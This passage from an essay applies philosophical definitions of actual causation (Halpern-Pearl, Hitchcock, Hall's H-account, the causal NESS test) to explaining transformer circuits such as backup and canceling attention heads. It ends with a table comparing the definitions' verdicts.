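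Halpern uses the same ranks for the needless antidote and concludes that it isn't a cause. That doesn't follow from his definition, because coffee with only the antidote and coffee with only the poison both have rank 1. To exclude the witness, we have to assume that poison is rarer than antidote. That assumption is sensible given what we know about poison, but we rarely know that much about an attention head.

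In later work with Hitchcock, Halpern allows some worlds to be neither more nor less normal than each other, and requires a witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* puts the distinction in the causal model itself by listing each variable's default and deviant values. Nappo (2016) criticizes the arguments for adding a normality ordering in *Causal Models and Default*.

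### What could count as normal inside a network

The obvious measure of normality in a network is how often something occurs on ordinary prompts. We could apply this measure to whole combinations of values. In the circuit with A and S, no prompt produces A = 0 together with S = −1, so the witness would be less normal than the actual run, and A would not count as a cause.

A = 0 with S = −1 is the same state as A = 0 with S′ = 0, so if we discard it, the primary head isn't a cause of the prediction either. Like a ban on unnatural combinations, discarding the state would leave us with little more than the but-for test.

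The updated version of the definition can avoid this problem in Suzy's case because it can use a witness in which neither child throws, which is normal. The modified version has to keep Billy's throw, so its witness is always one in which an accurate throw inexplicably misses.

We could instead rate each component's value separately. The components in the witness set then don't affect the comparison, because they have the same values in the witness as in the actual run, so only A's change from 1 to 0 matters. If 0 is at least as common as 1 for A, A is a cause whether we describe the later head as canceling it or backing it up.

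To separate the two descriptions, we have to decide which value of the later head counts as "off". Its most common value seems a reasonable choice, but in this circuit that depends on how often A is active, and so on which prompts we sample:

- On general text, A might nearly always be 0. Then S is nearly always 0 too, and in our run it has switched on to cancel A.
- On indirect object prompts, A might nearly always be 1. Then S is nearly always −1, and in our run it is in its usual state. It would leave that state only to make up for the loss of A.

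So the same head on the same run is a canceler relative to one set of prompts and a backup relative to another. Features from a sparse autoencoder have a more natural "off" value, since each is zero on most text. This makes the choice of "off" value less arbitrary, although someone still has to choose the autoencoder's training text.

The model still predicts "Mary" if we remove A and let S respond, but not if we remove A and hold S at its recorded value. Both results are true however we describe S, so for a single output, reporting them is more useful than arguing over the word "cause".

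### Chains of causes

The coffee story seems to give us one cause too many. We can make a similar mistake by assuming that a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. For example, a boulder made a hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive.

Suppose head D in a network responds to a misleading cue and subtracts 1 from the lead of "Mary". D also triggers a later head, C, which adds 1 to the lead. The equations are C = D and Y = C − D + 0.5, where Y is the lead. In the actual run, C and D are both 1, so Y is 0.5.

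D is a but-for cause of C's activity, and C is a but-for cause of "Mary", because without C the lead is −0.5. But D isn't a cause of "Mary", because the lead stays positive when we remove D, at 0.5 if C responds and 1.5 if we hold C at 1. A researcher who traced the prediction back from C to D might list D as a cause of "Mary", although D's direct effect lowers the lead.

The philosopher David Lewis would have accepted that verdict because he defined causation as a chain of dependence, which makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, causation isn't always transitive. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives conditions under which the first event in a chain of but-for causes is a cause of the last.

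In one of his counterexamples, Jim plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right forefinger. A dog bites his right hand, so he uses his left forefinger instead. The bite is a but-for cause of his pressing the button with his left hand. His pressing it that way is a but-for cause of the explosion, since one alternative is not pressing it at all. But the bite isn't a cause of the explosion, because Jim would have pressed the button with or without it.

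The chain breaks because neither value of "the dog bites" leads to "the button isn't pressed". The hiker's chain breaks for a different reason. The boulder affects the hiker's survival both directly and through the ducking, and the two effects cancel out. Halpern proves that if X<sub>1</sub> is a but-for cause of X<sub>2</sub>, and X<sub>2</sub> of X<sub>3</sub>, then X<sub>1</sub> is a but-for cause of X<sub>3</sub> whenever two conditions hold:

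- For every possible value of X<sub>2</sub>, some value of X<sub>1</sub> would produce it.
- X<sub>2</sub> lies on every causal path from X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>3</sub>.

Mueller argues that networks will rarely meet these conditions. Many neurons influence each later neuron, so any single one is unlikely to control its value. The number of paths that avoid any particular neuron also grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Mueller concludes that we should assume chains don't hold unless the middle component is a bottleneck through which all the information must pass.

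The conclusion is sound advice about what to take for granted, but it doesn't show that most chains fail. Halpern's two conditions guarantee that a chain holds, but a chain can also hold without them. When there are several paths, their effects may add up instead of canceling. Halpern suspects that most everyday chains hold, because people find it hard to think of ones that don't.

Mueller suggests that the entire residual stream could serve as a bottleneck, though one that is hard to interpret. Even this wouldn't guarantee that a chain holds, because a head can change the stream only in limited ways and may be unable to produce the values that would prevent "Mary". The head would then be like the dog, which could change how Jim pressed the button but not whether he pressed it.

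Halpern also gives a necessary and sufficient condition. There must be an alternative value of X<sub>1</sub> that leads to some value of X<sub>2</sub>, such that the two together change X<sub>3</sub>. Checking this in a network takes at least as much work as running the but-for test on the two ends of the chain, which means changing X<sub>1</sub>, letting the rest of the network respond and looking at X<sub>3</sub>. So we may as well run the but-for test.

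Mueller's study of Pythia 70M shows why the middle of a chain still matters. The original analysis kept only components that changed the final output, so it couldn't explain what activated the feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. Mueller graphed that feature's own causes and found a parallel chain for punctuation alongside the number features described earlier. This chain ran from commas in general to commas inside lists of numbers. The feature that promotes the next item turned out to respond mainly to numerical sequences.

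The graph also contained features for numbered citations in square brackets, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts. According to Mueller, a graph restricted to components that affect the output can't explain how its intermediate steps arise, but one that includes every local dependence soon becomes too large to read. Mueller thinks the restricted graph may be enough for someone who wants to edit or prune a model, but recommends including at least some of the local causes for someone who wants to predict how the model will generalize.

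An explanation of a single output can include them too if it labels them as causes of an intermediate event and not of the output.

### Following a single path

Other definitions of actual causation change some of these verdicts. Halpern considers Hitchcock's 2001 definition the closest to the modified version. To apply it, we choose one causal path from the candidate to the outcome, freeze every variable off that path at its actual value, and run the but-for test. For the head that S cancels, we choose the direct path from A to Y and freeze S, so A is a cause under this definition too.

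The two definitions differ when a signal travels along two routes. Suppose head E outputs 1, later heads F and G each copy it, and Y = F + G − 0.5, so Y is 1.5 in the actual run. If we remove E, F and G both drop to 0, Y falls to −0.5, and the model no longer predicts "Mary". E is therefore a but-for cause. But if we test only the path through F, we hold G at 1, so removing E lowers Y only to 0.5 and the model still predicts "Mary". The path through G gives the same result, so E isn't a cause under Hitchcock's definition.

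This would be a serious problem in a transformer, where every later component can read what an earlier head writes to the residual stream. An early head that detects the repeated name could supply several name movers at once. Hitchcock's definition could fail to count that early head as a cause on any prompt where one of those name movers was enough to produce the output. Researchers who use *path patching*, a form of activation patching that sends a change along selected routes only, could miss the head for the same reason if they tested one route at a time. Hitchcock has a variant that lets the variables off the path change within limits. It handles this case, but according to Halpern it has other problems.

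Hall discusses a different path-based definition, which he calls the *H-account*. Like the original Halpern-Pearl definition, it lets us set variables off the path to values they didn't actually have. But when the candidate cause has its actual value, those settings must not change the value of any variable on the path.

That requirement is too strict when contributions add up. Suppose the logit is a variable in the example where two heads add 100 and 60 units to it and 50 would be enough. To show that the first head matters, we have to switch off the second, which lowers the logit from 160 to 100. The logit is on the path, so the H-account rejects the test, and neither head is a cause. Halpern makes the same objection using a machine that counts votes. Almost everything in a transformer passes through such a sum. Hall's own theory goes beyond the H-account by using defaults, but Hitchcock's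 (2009) reply, also called *Structural Equations and Causation*, presents counterexamples to Hall's theory.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a test called the *NESS test*, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The events in the set must all have happened and together been enough for the outcome, but they would not have been enough without the cause. Hart and Honoré described the test, and Richard Wright developed it in detail.

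Halpern objects that the NESS test doesn't define "enough", so he defines it using causal models. A set of events is *sufficient* if, as in condition SC3, it guarantees the outcome in every context. It is *strongly sufficient* if it remains sufficient when we add any other events that actually happened. Halpern's *causal NESS test* requires a strongly sufficient set that stops being strongly sufficient when we remove the candidate cause.

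The stronger notion handles preemption much as AC2(b) does. Billy's throw is sufficient to break the bottle, but it stops being sufficient when we add the fact that his rock didn't hit.

Halpern proves that causes under this test are always single events. If either of two heads is enough for "Mary", each is a cause by itself, as it is under the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions. Researchers would not have to search for joint causes, but they would have to search for strongly sufficient sets instead.

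For a language model, "every context" means every prompt, and no small set of head outputs is likely to guarantee "Mary" on all of them. Halpern describes a similar difficulty with an election that officials would call off in bad weather. No set of votes guarantees a win in every context, so the victory has no cause. He lets the user restrict the test to a chosen set of contexts. Checking sufficiency on a chosen set of prompts resembles denoising the same components on each prompt.

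A worse problem with Halpern's formal version is that it can reject a but-for cause, as the philosopher Sander Beckers points out in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). In his example, a supervisor shoots the victim because a trainee hasn't. The victim would have lived if the supervisor hadn't fired, yet the causal NESS test doesn't count the supervisor's shot as a cause.

The backup circuit shows why. Suppose a prompt leaves A at 0, so S′ is 1 and the backup produces "Mary". Switching the backup off would change the prediction. But one head or the other produces "Mary" in every context of this small model, and adding facts about the actual run doesn't alter that. The empty set is therefore strongly sufficient, so no event can be a necessary part of a larger set. Under this definition, the backup isn't a cause even after it has taken over, which makes the definition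 a poor choice for studying networks.

Beckers is also critical of the Halpern-Pearl definition. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), he complains that Halpern and Pearl never argue that the updated AC2(b) captures sufficiency, and that they justify the change by the examples it gets right. Albantakis and colleagues object to the same way of developing definitions. Beckers draws attention to a stricter condition that Halpern and Pearl mentioned in 2005, *strong causation*, which adds a third clause to AC2:

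- AC2(c): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w]φ for every setting w of W.

This clause requires the candidate cause to guarantee the outcome whatever values the variables in W take. Halpern and Pearl considered it too strong, but Beckers thinks it expresses a kind of sufficiency.

In a network, the clause makes the range of allowed values even more important. If a total of 50 units is enough to produce "Mary", a head that adds 60 guarantees that output when the other head can only add 0 or 100. If the other head could add −30, the total could fall to 30, and the clause would fail.

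The table compares the definitions on four small circuits. For the causal NESS test, the contexts are all the ways of switching the independent heads on or off.

| Candidate | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Hitchcock's single path | H-account | Causal NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, which S cancels or backs up | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Head E, copied by two heads, either of which is enough | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
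| One of two independent heads, either of which is enough, with their sum as a variable | Part of a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| A backup that has taken over from an inactive primary | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The modified version correctly identifies both but-for causes, E and the active backup, and is the only one of the four that identifies the two redundant heads as a joint cause. The equations are the same whether S is a backup for A or cancels it, so none of the four can treat A as a cause in the first case but not in the second. Beckers's definitions have the same limitation because they also use only the model and the context.
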